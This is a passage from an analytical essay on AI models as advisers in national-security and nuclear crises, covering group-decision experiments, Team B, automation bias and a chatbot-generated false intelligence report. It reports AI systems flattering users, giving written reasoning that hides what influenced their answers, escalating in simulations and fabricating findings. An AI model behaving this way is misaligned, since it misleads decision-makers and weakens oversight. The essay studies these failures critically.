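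That is true of most suppliers of closed models. A refusal shows the user that something is wrong, but an answer that is too cautious because the company trained its model to avoid embarrassing replies looks like any other advice. Payne suspected that something like this explained GPT-5.2's restraint.

Governments can also pressure suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that allows agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against administration policy. A company that wants to keep its contract then has a reason to train its models to give answers that officials like. There is no public evidence that any company has slanted its models' analysis of foreign adversaries in this way.

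By May 2026 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the War Department, had agreed to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says this variety protects it from depending on one supplier. Having several suppliers does make a contract dispute less disruptive. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that military planners were using Claude daily, together with the Pentagon's Maven system, and the president's order gave the department six months to phase out Claude. But a staff that changed models in the middle of a crisis might find the simulated adversary behaving differently, as Payne's simulated adversaries did from one model to the next.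 The department has not published the full range of its uses of AI (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much it uses these models for advice on nuclear matters.

### Rival advisers and Team B

If every owner slants its adviser, a president could let several agencies run their own and compare the answers. The military services' dissents of 1960 were an early version of this, and Robert McNamara later used civilian analysts as a check on the services. Competition let readers see the disagreement in 1960, but in 1967 it ended in a bargain, and the published estimate hid the disagreement by leaving the disputed people out of the total.

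The best-known test of competitive analysis came in 1976. Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that official estimates understated the Soviet threat, and George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let panels of outsiders examine the same secret evidence as the agencies' analysts. Three panels, together known as Team B, studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on objectives, and the organizers chose its members for their gloomier view of Soviet strategy.

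Pipes's panel criticized the agencies for mirror-imaging and for concentrating on weapons while neglecting what Soviet leaders wanted them for. Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest that the second complaint had some basis. But the panel's inferences were poor. It forecast about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as the Soviets had built by then. It found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might already have one. In 1960 the Army had instead treated missing evidence as a sign of absence, and had been closer to the truth.

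Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst who reviewed the exercise after much of the record became public, concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong and that they consistently exaggerated the danger. Pipes's defenders can reply that Soviet war plans did include early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe, but those plans show how Moscow meant to fight a war, not that Moscow wanted one. A CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates, though lower than Team B's, had also tended to overstate how quickly the Soviets would modernize their strategic forces.

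The small group of 1960 did better with members from rival services because it examined particular places and asked whether missiles were there. Team B argued about Soviet ambitions, which no photograph could settle, and its organizers had chosen the members of the panel on objectives for their opinions. Rival AI advisers would probably be most useful on factual questions, such as whether a unit has left its barracks. On questions about intentions, they could at least state which assumptions led to their different answers.

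AI makes a Team B easy to produce, since a model can write the opposing case in minutes, but an official could also keep ordering new versions until one supported him. If the Pentagon, the CIA and the State Department all used the same company's model, their advisers would differ only in the files and instructions each agency supplied. A president's staff could swap those files and instructions between advisers to see which answers changed.

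## Whether a group listens to a machine that disagrees

The fourth premise of the argument for AI advisers is that leaders listen when the adviser disagrees with them. A model can write the opposing case in minutes, but that helps only if someone takes the case seriously. The model may also recommend what the group already wants, leaving leaders with no disagreement to consider.

### A committee of people and a committee of GPT-4

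*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a crisis game that George Mason University ran in December 2023 with two committees, one made up of people and one simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4. In the game, set in 2026, an American destroyer breaks down near the Taiwan Strait, Chinese vessels surround it, and gunfire turns back a helicopter on its way to help. Nine people played the deputies committee, the officials just below cabinet rank who prepare decisions for the president. GPT-4 used the same briefing to play the same nine officials and the committee as a whole. Staff members played China against each committee separately, over three turns of about 40 minutes.

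The human committee allowed its commander to use lethal force as a last resort to reach the ship. Later it threatened to escort merchant ships through the strait and told China that an attack on American forces, including satellites, would be an act of war. GPT-4's committee ordered the fleet to act defensively and relied mostly on diplomacy. It also suggested several measures the human players had missed, such as evacuation plans and a campaign against Chinese propaganda.

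The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these suggestions, and often adopted them, if their staff or an AI had made them. This supports the fourth premise only weakly. The players were talking about advice they never received, and the suggestions would have added to their plan without contradicting it. Jaffer and Jones don't report that anyone would have dropped the threats of force because GPT-4 advised restraint.

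The China team backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4's committee it invaded Kinmen and Matsu, two small islands near China's coast. The team thought the humans were more ready to fight. However, its members were Americans who had heard some of the human committee's discussions, and the university played the game only once.

Other studies found models much readier to escalate, including Lamparth's comparison with national security experts and Payne's tournament. Several differences could explain the contrast:

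- **The model.** The players at George Mason suspected that safety guardrails had made GPT-4 cautious. Models also differ a great deal from one another, as they did in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark.
- **The prompt.** GPT-4 knew the nine officials only by their titles. Payne gave his models detailed characters to play and strong reasons to escalate.
- **The task.** GPT-4 wrote recommendations for a committee. Payne's models played to win.

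Which committee was more aggressive also depends on what counts as aggressive. The human committee made more threats, but it had decided not to fight for Kinmen and Matsu because it thought nobody could defend them. On the last turn, GPT-4's committee raised military readiness and recommended preparing a rapid response near the same islands, so it may have been more warlike on that question.

A government can't assume that its AI adviser will be more cautious or more hawkish than its officials. It would have to compare the particular system, with its standing instructions, against them. An adviser also wastes the group's time if it disagrees only because it hasn't kept up with events. For example, GPT-4 kept the safety of American personnel as its first priority after the destroyer was under way again, while the human players moved on to keeping the strait open.

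### Assigned and sincere dissent

A sincere dissenter thinks the plan is wrong, while a devil's advocate has been assigned to object. Either may also bring information the group lacked, which can change minds no matter who supplies it, as the U-2 photographs did in 1962.

An example with invented numbers shows one difference between a sincere dissenter and a devil's advocate. Suppose half the plans a group favours are bad, and a sincere dissenter objects to 60% of the bad plans and 20% of the good ones. His objection raises the chance that a plan is bad from 50% to 75%, even before he explains it. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so his objection leaves the chance at 50%. Only his arguments can change it, and the group may discount those because he would have argued against any plan.

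By this reasoning, an AI adviser instructed to attack the president's plan is a devil's advocate. One that gives its own estimate before anyone tells it what the president prefers is closer to a sincere dissenter, because whether it objects depends on the plan. This holds whether or not the machine believes anything, though that may matter to the people listening.

Experiments suggest that a dissenter's sincerity affects listeners. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate and found that the sincere dissenter stimulated people's thinking better than all three. In a related experiment of the same year, whose abstract appears in the blog post *Is "Devil's Advocate" a bad way to improve decision making?*, sincere dissent led people to produce more original thoughts, consider the opposite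 position more and change their minds more, while the devil's advocate strengthened the views they already held. Nemeth has since argued against using devil's advocates, for instance in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*.

One explanation is that a sincere dissenter risks his standing in the group, so the others have to wonder why he thinks the risk is worthwhile. A devil's advocate doesn't raise that question because he was told to disagree.

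Groups can even turn a sincere dissenter into a devil's advocate. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against escalating the Vietnam War because he thought it would fail. James Thomson, who had served in the White House, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues came to treat Ball as their devil's advocate. They invited him to make his case from time to time, felt that they had given it a fair hearing, and went on escalating. An AI adviser permanently assigned to object could easily end up in the same position.

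Some evidence does support using devil's advocates. In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, the management scholar Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they heard a devil's advocate criticize a plan than when they heard only an expert's recommendation. The advantage was less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Schwenk's result is compatible with Nemeth's, because a devil's advocate can be better than unchallenged expert advice and still be worse than a sincere dissenter.

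A devil's advocate may help least in groups whose members already agree, although those are the groups that need one. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options and could persist with a losing one. Assigning a devil's advocate reduced this persistence in groups whose members had started with different preferences. *The dissemination of critical unshared information* reports that groups with a dissenting minority made more use of facts that only some members knew, and that groups did better still when every member preferred a different option.

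In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed a system called multiple advocacy that relies on real disagreement. Officials who hold different views argue them in front of the president, who listens like a magistrate. An aide keeps the debate fair by strengthening the weaker side and bringing in views that nobody represents. George thought this would work only if the sides had comparable information, staff and skill, the president took part, and there was enough time for debate.

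AI could help with the imbalance in staff. A few State Department officials who doubted an air strike could use a model to check the military's assumptions overnight, which would otherwise take dozens of analysts. A sincere human dissenter would then defend the argument in the meeting. This avoids the problem that Nemeth found, but it depends on at least one official having doubts.

### Language models in group discussions

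In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) formed 120 groups from 350 people and asked each group to predict whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A separate prediction program also gave forecasts, which were often wrong. In four of the five versions of the experiment, GPT-3.5 joined the group's chat as devil's advocate. It argued against either the program's forecast or the group's initial majority view, and it either posted questions once or kept replying.

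Groups were significantly more accurate than those with no devil's advocate only when GPT-3.5 argued against the program and replied throughout. The evidence for this is thin, because a difference that large would appear by chance almost 5% of the time even if the devil's advocate had no real effect, and Chiang and colleagues made four such comparisons. When GPT-3.5 argued against the majority of the group, as an AI adviser would have to do to break up groupthink, it had no significant effect on accuracy.

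People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than people in groups without a devil's advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument made them uncomfortable. A president might get rid of a helpful adviser because of the same discomfort. Participants also tired of GPT-3.5 when it repeated itself, and one suggested they "Let the devil dance by its own". A better model would presumably repeat itself less.

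Later experiments gave the machine a wider role. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) used a task that psychologists call a hidden profile. Five people choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event, and each person sees only some of the facts. Each person's facts favour Myloria, but all the facts together favour Eldoron. GPT-4o facilitated some of the 281 groups. It was given none of the facts, and it sent a message every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and keep track of the pros and cons.

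| | No help | One written reminder to share facts | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

GPT-4o got more people to contribute, and its groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. They did not choose better, and the differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. Many groups brought up enough facts to reject Myloria but chose it anyway. Their members seem to have given extra weight to facts about the city they had all preferred at the start.

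*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with GPT-5. In the experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. GPT-5 summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when a group seemed to agree too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without help (33%), compared with 26 of the 46 groups in which GPT-5 wrote to everyone together (57%) and 26 of the 46 in which it wrote to each member privately (57%).

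GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4o, but its task was also easier in one respect. In the hiring task, each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group disagreed from the start and GPT-5 had no shared belief to overcome. A national security team that already agrees is more like Alsobay and colleagues' groups, whose members all began with the same wrong favourite.

Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous. Groups with GPT-5 were far more likely to vote unanimously, and their members sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. So some of the gain may have come from GPT-5 helping people agree, which is the opposite of a devil's advocate's job. GPT-5 did three things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of its devil's advocacy.

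Strangers in an online chat have no boss to please, but *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes groups with unequal power in which a language model played devil's advocate. One junior member said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. The effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member thought deciding without AI would take less energy. Researchers have also used a language model to paraphrase a junior member's message and share it with the group anonymously, which often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied. That counts against using an AI adviser to collect officials' doubts and pass them on without names, though people with careers at stake may value anonymity more than paid volunteers do.

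### Structured techniques

Intelligence agencies have tried to build disagreement into the analysis, so that it doesn't depend on anyone speaking up. The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst makes a table with every plausible explanation across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks which evidence fits each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. In 1984 the table would have included a column for the explanation that the Soviets were genuinely afraid.

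Tests of the method have been disappointing. David Mandel and colleagues (2018) compared intelligence analysts who had just learned it with others from the same intake who had not. Those who used it were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts helped much more, reducing the average error by 61%. Paul Lehner and colleagues reported in 2008 that the method reduced bias toward a first guess, but only among people with no experience as analysts.

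A language model could fill in such a table in minutes. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, has a programme called REASON to develop software that points out overlooked evidence and weak reasoning in analysts' drafts. Mandel's result is a reason to judge such software by the accuracy of the final forecasts, because a fuller table may not improve them.

### Asking until the model agrees

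In all the experiments with groups, the researchers wrote the model's instructions and the participants couldn't change them. In a crisis, the people who most need to be challenged may write the prompts themselves. A president may type his own questions, or an aide who wants an air strike may type them for him.

Many models tend to give answers that fit users' stated views, a fault called sycophancy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic documented it in 2023 in five AI assistants. In one test, the user responded to the assistant's answer to a factual question by saying that it didn't seem right, and Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The team traced part of the problem to training, because the people who rate answers sometimes prefer a convincing reply that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because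 it had made the model flatter users. Developers have since worked to reduce the fault, and newer models may resist better on factual questions. But a question about what a foreign leader will do has no known answer to keep the model from adopting the user's opinion.

The obvious precaution is to hide the president's preference. A staff member with no stake in the decision could word the question neutrally and give each option the same space. This is hard to do, because the order of the options or the choice of background papers can reveal which option the writer prefers.

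Even if the model has no tendency to flatter, its answers vary between runs, so an aide can make an endorsement more likely by asking repeatedly. Suppose that half the plans a president considers are good, and that a model endorses a good plan in 80% of runs and a bad plan in 20%. If an aide asks once and the model endorses the plan, the chance that the plan is good rises from 50% to 80%. If the aide asks up to five times and stops at the first endorsement, a good plan will almost always get one, and a bad plan will get one 67% of the time. An endorsement then raises the chance that the plan is good to only about 60%. A president who hears that "the AI agrees" and doesn't know how many times the aide asked will still think the chance is 80%.

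A log of every prompt and answer would correct this, as long as someone outside the aide's office reads it before the meeting. The president could then ask what share of the answers supported the plan.

### One more voice, or Henry Kissinger

The experts in the Carnegie workshop gave Chivvis and Kavanagh two views of an AI adviser. It could be one more voice in the room, or it could be like Henry Kissinger, someone an intelligence analyst would hesitate to contradict.

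When a machine argued against what the group wanted, people mostly kept their view, and some laughed at the machine. When a program recommended an answer, groups relied on it too heavily, and Chiang and colleagues cite their earlier finding that groups do this more than individuals. If officials behave the same way, they will give an AI adviser little weight when it objects to the president's plan and too much when it endorses the plan, which would make groupthink worse.

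Kissinger had influence as Richard Nixon's national security adviser partly because he chaired committees that decided which options reached the president, and because Nixon wanted to hear from him. A president could give an AI adviser some of that standing, for example by reading its objections before hearing from anyone else. But the president could also withdraw that standing after the first unwelcome answer.

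One proposed safeguard against deference is an institutional duty to challenge what the machine recommends, backed by training in how such systems fail. Britain has a partial model. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticized the government's decision-making, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook in 2018, *The Good Operation*, which invites everyone to challenge a plan and explains how to do so reasonably. Since 2022 the ministry has also had an office that tests its assumptions with outside experts and wargames. Leaders can ignore such an office if it sits too far from them in the organization, but it may start to think like them if it sits too close.

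People can neglect any such duty or perform it as a routine. American agencies already had procedures for challenging assumptions in 2002 and didn't use them on Iraq's weapons. If someone must always object to the machine, the group can discount the objection as it would a devil's advocate's, because it was assigned. It would be better for officials to write down their own estimates before they see the machine's and then explain any large difference, because an official whose estimate really does differ is a sincere dissenter.

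The duty to challenge the machine could also work against the fourth premise. People tend to examine unwelcome advice more closely than welcome advice, so a general duty would give officials a respectable way to dismiss the machine's objections. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the closest scrutiny when the AI adviser agrees with the president.

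## Opacity and unearned authority

The fifth premise of the case for AI advisers is that leaders give the adviser no more weight than it deserves. Requiring officials to scrutinize its advice most closely when they like it helps only if they can find something to scrutinize. A language model usually gives them less to scrutinize than a human specialist would.

### A right answer that nobody can check

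Opacity means users, and often developers, can't see why a model gave its answer. A language model computes its reply from billions of numerical settings, and no single setting corresponds to a reason. An opaque adviser may well be right about what Beijing will do, but a president can't tell when to doubt its answers.

Error is a separate problem from opacity, and some errors can be found without understanding how a system works. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter in which the senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons cite public reports that an AI targeting system relied on outdated geographical data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. The letter doesn't independently confirm those reports. If they are accurate, checking the date of the data would have revealed the mistake.

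Automation bias is the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability justifies. The fault is the user's, so it can occur even with a fully transparent machine. An officer who could check every source behind a report but doesn't is as exposed to its errors as one who has no sources to check. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an opaque adviser that is nearly always right.

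Human advisers are opaque too. Llewellyn Thompson could not have explained every step from his talks with Khrushchev to his advice on 27 October 1962, but Kennedy could question him and knew what his judgement was based on. People also rely on things they don't understand if the record is good, as doctors do with drugs that work for unknown reasons. An AI adviser could earn that kind of trust on everyday questions but not on nuclear crises, so in a crisis a leader has to rely on the model's own explanation, which makes it important that the explanation is true.

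### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often this reasoning discloses what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for instance a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, apparently because of the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

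In a crisis, the hint could be a phrase in a background paper that reveals which option the president prefers. The model might lean toward that option and then explain its choice with a page about Chinese shipping that doesn't mention the president.

Another Anthropic team traced the computation inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it added 36 and 59. Some internal steps estimated the sum, and others worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. The answer was right, but the explanation did not describe what the model had done.

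Stronger models may give fewer made-up reasons. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. GPT-4o mini gave contradictory answers, each with a plausible argument, in about 13% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 0.04% of pairs when it reasoned at length.

There is also evidence that written reasoning affects what a model decides. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint test in 2025 with hints so complicated that a model had to work something out to use them, and the written reasoning almost always revealed the hint. Touchent found that how often Claude launched a nuclear strike depended heavily on the language it reasoned in, which could hardly have happened if the written reasoning had no effect on the decision.

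So a model's written reasoning is probably most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, as in calculating how long a fleet would take to reach Taiwan. A model can judge that Xi Jinping is bluffing without working anything out, and the reasons it writes down are then more likely to justify a conclusion it reached some other way. This is an extrapolation, because Chen's team used questions with known answers. A better check, which doesn't rely on the model's account of itself, is for staff to delete a suspect sentence from the prompt, ask again several times and see whether the answer changes.

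### How far people defer

On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, an officer there, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. Petrov later said he had doubted the Americans would attack with so few missiles and had not fully trusted the new system.

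A survey experiment modelled on that night presented 113 people with five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also read a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI system trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

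| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 8.8% (3 of 34) |
| AI that had performed well in all four earlier crises | 31.4% (11 of 35) |
| AI that had failed badly in one earlier crisis | 9.1% (4 of 44) |

Only these head counts fit the percentages and the total. With groups this small, the real gap between the first two rows could be from about 5 to 41 percentage points.

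Four good performances are a weak basis for trust, since a system that is right 80% of the time has a 41% chance of being right four times in a row. The participants had also seen the 25 indicators the AI had supposedly used, so its estimate gave them no new facts. A president whose AI adviser had read thousands of secret reports would have a better reason to defer to it, which would make it harder to notice when he was deferring too much.

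The last row suggests that officials should watch a system fail during training. But the fifth crisis was a false alarm for everyone, so people who had learned to ignore the AI would have done just as well in it, and would have done badly if the warning had been genuine. The experiment also had no group that received the same bad advice from a human expert, so it can't show that people defer to machines in particular. And 68% of participants said they had no significant relevant expertise.

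The experimenter also gave the crises to two language models, ten times for each version. In the fifth crisis, neither model struck first without the AI's advice, but with it GPT-3.5 struck first in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In explaining five of its nine strikes, GPT-3.5 cited the indicators as the danger and did not mention the advice. Both models are old, but the result is a reason to be wary of relying on one model to check another's report.

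Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same holds for officials, an official who has used a chatbot for a few months may be a bigger risk than one who never has.

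Studies of officials are rarer and less alarming. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than equivalent advice from a human expert. A scandal had just broken over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for benefit fraud, so the civil servants had reason to be wary. Their caution fits the idea that seeing a system fail makes people more careful.

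Soldiers under time pressure have acted on a computer's mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognizing threats rather than spotting false alarms.

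Defense One reports on two studies of language models from early 2026. In the first, a Wharton team found that users spent less and less time checking a model's answers, a pattern the researchers called "cognitive surrender". In one of their experiments, access to a model raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. In the second study, from Princeton, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fit the user's existing guess, which made people more confident but no closer to the rule. A president who asks a model for evidence that Beijing is preparing to attack could likewise become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

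### The Chinese ship

Laundering a judgement means passing a weak judgement through a process that strips its caveats and makes it look established. People did this long before AI. Before the Bay of Pigs, the Joint Chiefs' staff put the odds of success at about 30%, but in the paper that reached Kennedy this became "a fair chance". Its author later said he had expected readers to take the phrase to mean not very good.

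AI can do the laundering faster. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described a recent example for CNN, and the website nuclear-news (2026) carries their article in full. It gives this sequence:

1. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence had come from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii.
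2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.
4. The report circulated across the military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Commanders planned to intercept the ship, aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board.
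5. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report, learned that AI had helped to produce it, and found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

The third step added no evidence but changed how the finding looked. Officials may ask where a chatbot's reply came from, but when they read a standard report, they will tend to assume that an analyst has already asked. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that there is no information on what checks the report went through, and that the analyst may not have known the chatbot was wrong.

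The model's opacity probably mattered less than the lack of links from the report's conclusion to its sources. Officials found the mistake by going back over the report, and nothing in CNN's account suggests they needed to know how the chatbot worked. This is fairly good news for advocates of AI advisers, because governments can't yet require a model to be understandable, but they can require a report to link every claim to the original intercept or document. Such links help most with physical facts, though. If the report had claimed that Xi was about to attack Taiwan, officials would have had no document like a manifest to check it against.

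The account of the episode relies on four anonymous sources, not all of whom confirmed every detail. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is an opinion about how China would have reacted. Lillis and Cohen could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

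Officials have neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command did not answer CNN, and that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer AFP. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a defence official says the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". The senators who wrote about Minab have asked inspectors general to investigate both cases.

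In their letter, they ask for standards that keep every AI-generated error out of finished intelligence, which no human or machine analyst could do. A more realistic standard would make errors easy to trace before anyone acts on them. According to Lillis and Cohen, the government has no single standard for verifying what its AI tools produce, and several sources thought young analysts were the most likely to trust the tools uncritically.

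Nobody in this case was using a nuclear weapon or a nuclear command system, so a promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions would not have applied. The Arms Control Association therefore argues that governments should also examine AI in conventional forces and sensors, because it can create false confidence in the information leaders use to make nuclear decisions.

### One report counted three times

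Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, commented on the episode in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. He said the remedy was the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. This works only if the sources are independent of each other.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a ship is carrying weapons components, or odds of 1 to 4. They then receive a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. This multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 4, or 43%. Now suppose a commander reads the report, then hears the same claim in a morning briefing that drew on it and from a liaison officer who attended the briefing. If he takes these for three independent sources, he will multiply the odds by three each time.

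| Times he counts the report | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Twice | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three times | 27 to 4 | 87% |

At a 43% chance that the ship carries the shipment, boarding makes sense only if letting a real shipment through would be at least 1.3 times as bad as boarding an innocent Chinese ship. At 87%, boarding makes sense even if letting the shipment through would be only about 0.15 times as bad. CNN doesn't say that anyone counted the report on the Chinese ship more than once.

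Intelligence officers call this problem circular reporting, and it can occur without AI. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence in 2000 and 2001 that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American defence intelligence sent out almost a hundred reports based on his claims. He later admitted he had made the story up.

AI makes repetition easier to produce and harder to spot. Within a minute, a model can turn one report into a summary, a slide and a set of talking points, all worded differently enough that they don't look like copies. If the report then goes into a database that another chatbot searches, that chatbot may confirm the claim by citing the report. The remedy is to count original sources instead of reports, and software that traced each claim to its first source could do much of this.

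A chatbot's polished presentation can mislead even a commander who does the arithmetic correctly. Suppose he thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and the chatbot reports a finding that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. His estimate should rise to 27%. If he treats the finding as ten times as likely because it arrives in the usual format, his estimate will rise to 71%.

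The result also depends on the starting estimate. If officials first estimated that 1% of cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, one report would raise the chance for this ship to about 3%, and even counting the report three times would raise it to only 21%.

### When a number informs

Precise numbers can also make a weak judgement seem authoritative. The literature on generative AI in nuclear crises calls a danger of this kind "synthetic foresight". Planners have traditionally separated forecasting, which uses data to estimate how likely a near-term event is, from foresight, which imagines a variety of futures to prepare leaders for surprises. A language model can write a vivid account of how China might escalate and put a percentage beside it, and a leader may then mistake an imagined scenario for a tested prediction.

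According to this argument, the model only expresses the uncertainty as a probability and doesn't reduce it. The most striking scenario then draws attention away from the others, including those in which the two sides settle, and an ambiguous move by the adversary starts to look like the next step in that scenario. The argument also covers feedback between two sides that both use such systems. It is plausible, but it is based on reasoning and fictional scenarios, not tests of how leaders respond.

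Experiments by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) partly contradict it. The researchers gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the odds stated in either words or numbers. Those who read numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather more information. A number may make the chance of failure harder to overlook, as it might have for Kennedy if he had read "30%" instead of "a fair chance".

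But when the professionals had to estimate the odds themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those whose estimates were worst. So numbers may help the president who reads an assessment but mislead the officer who writes it, and that officer may also be checking the AI adviser's figures.

In the false-alarm experiment, participants who read that the chance of a launch was 67% struck first more than three times as often, which seems to point the other way. But Friedman and colleagues compared words with numbers for the same kind of assessment, whereas the 67% was badly out of line with the visible evidence and came with a recommendation to strike from a system that had performed well four times. The recommendation and the system's record probably did more to persuade participants than the number itself.

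Precise forecasts are informative when the forecaster has a track record. In a 2018 study of 888,328 forecasts about world politics, Friedman and others found that rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories made them less accurate, so the finer figures contained real information. Those forecasters had answered many questions and learned the outcomes. No one can build a similar record for nuclear crises. Even with a perfect record of comparable cases, it would take about 36 crises to tell a true 10% chance from a 20% one, and about 900 to tell 10% from 12%. The odds in Peters's Hainan example are far more precise than any such record could justify.

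McNamara's Pentagon struggled with the authority of quantified advice in the 1960s, but an AI adviser could avoid the same mistakes. It could give a probability as a range, such as 5% to 20%, and identify the evidence that would change it most. It should also distinguish simulations from forecasts, because a hurried staff officer can shorten "nuclear use in 60 of 300 simulated runs" to "a 20% chance of nuclear use".

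## Systems analysis in McNamara's Pentagon

In the 1960s, Robert McNamara's Pentagon gave presidents a new kind of numerical advice about nuclear war. This advice made a judgement about what Soviet leaders feared look like a calculated requirement for missiles. Many of the working papers are now public, so the episode is a good test of whether leaders give quantified advice the weight it deserves.

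### A method from RAND

Systems analysis is a way of choosing between expensive options. The analyst states an objective, lists the ways of reaching it, estimates what each would cost and achieve, and looks for the point at which more spending buys little. It grew out of the operations research of the Second World War, in which scientists worked out how to use existing equipment better, for instance by calculating how large a convoy should be. After the war, analysts at RAND extended the method to forces that nobody had built yet, so they also had to guess what the enemy would build.

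McNamara came to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company in 1961 and hired several of these analysts to make defence decisions more rational, according to Glenn Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*. One of them was Alain Enthoven, an economist who had joined RAND in 1956. He led the Pentagon's systems analysis work and became an assistant secretary in 1965, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Alain C. Enthoven*.

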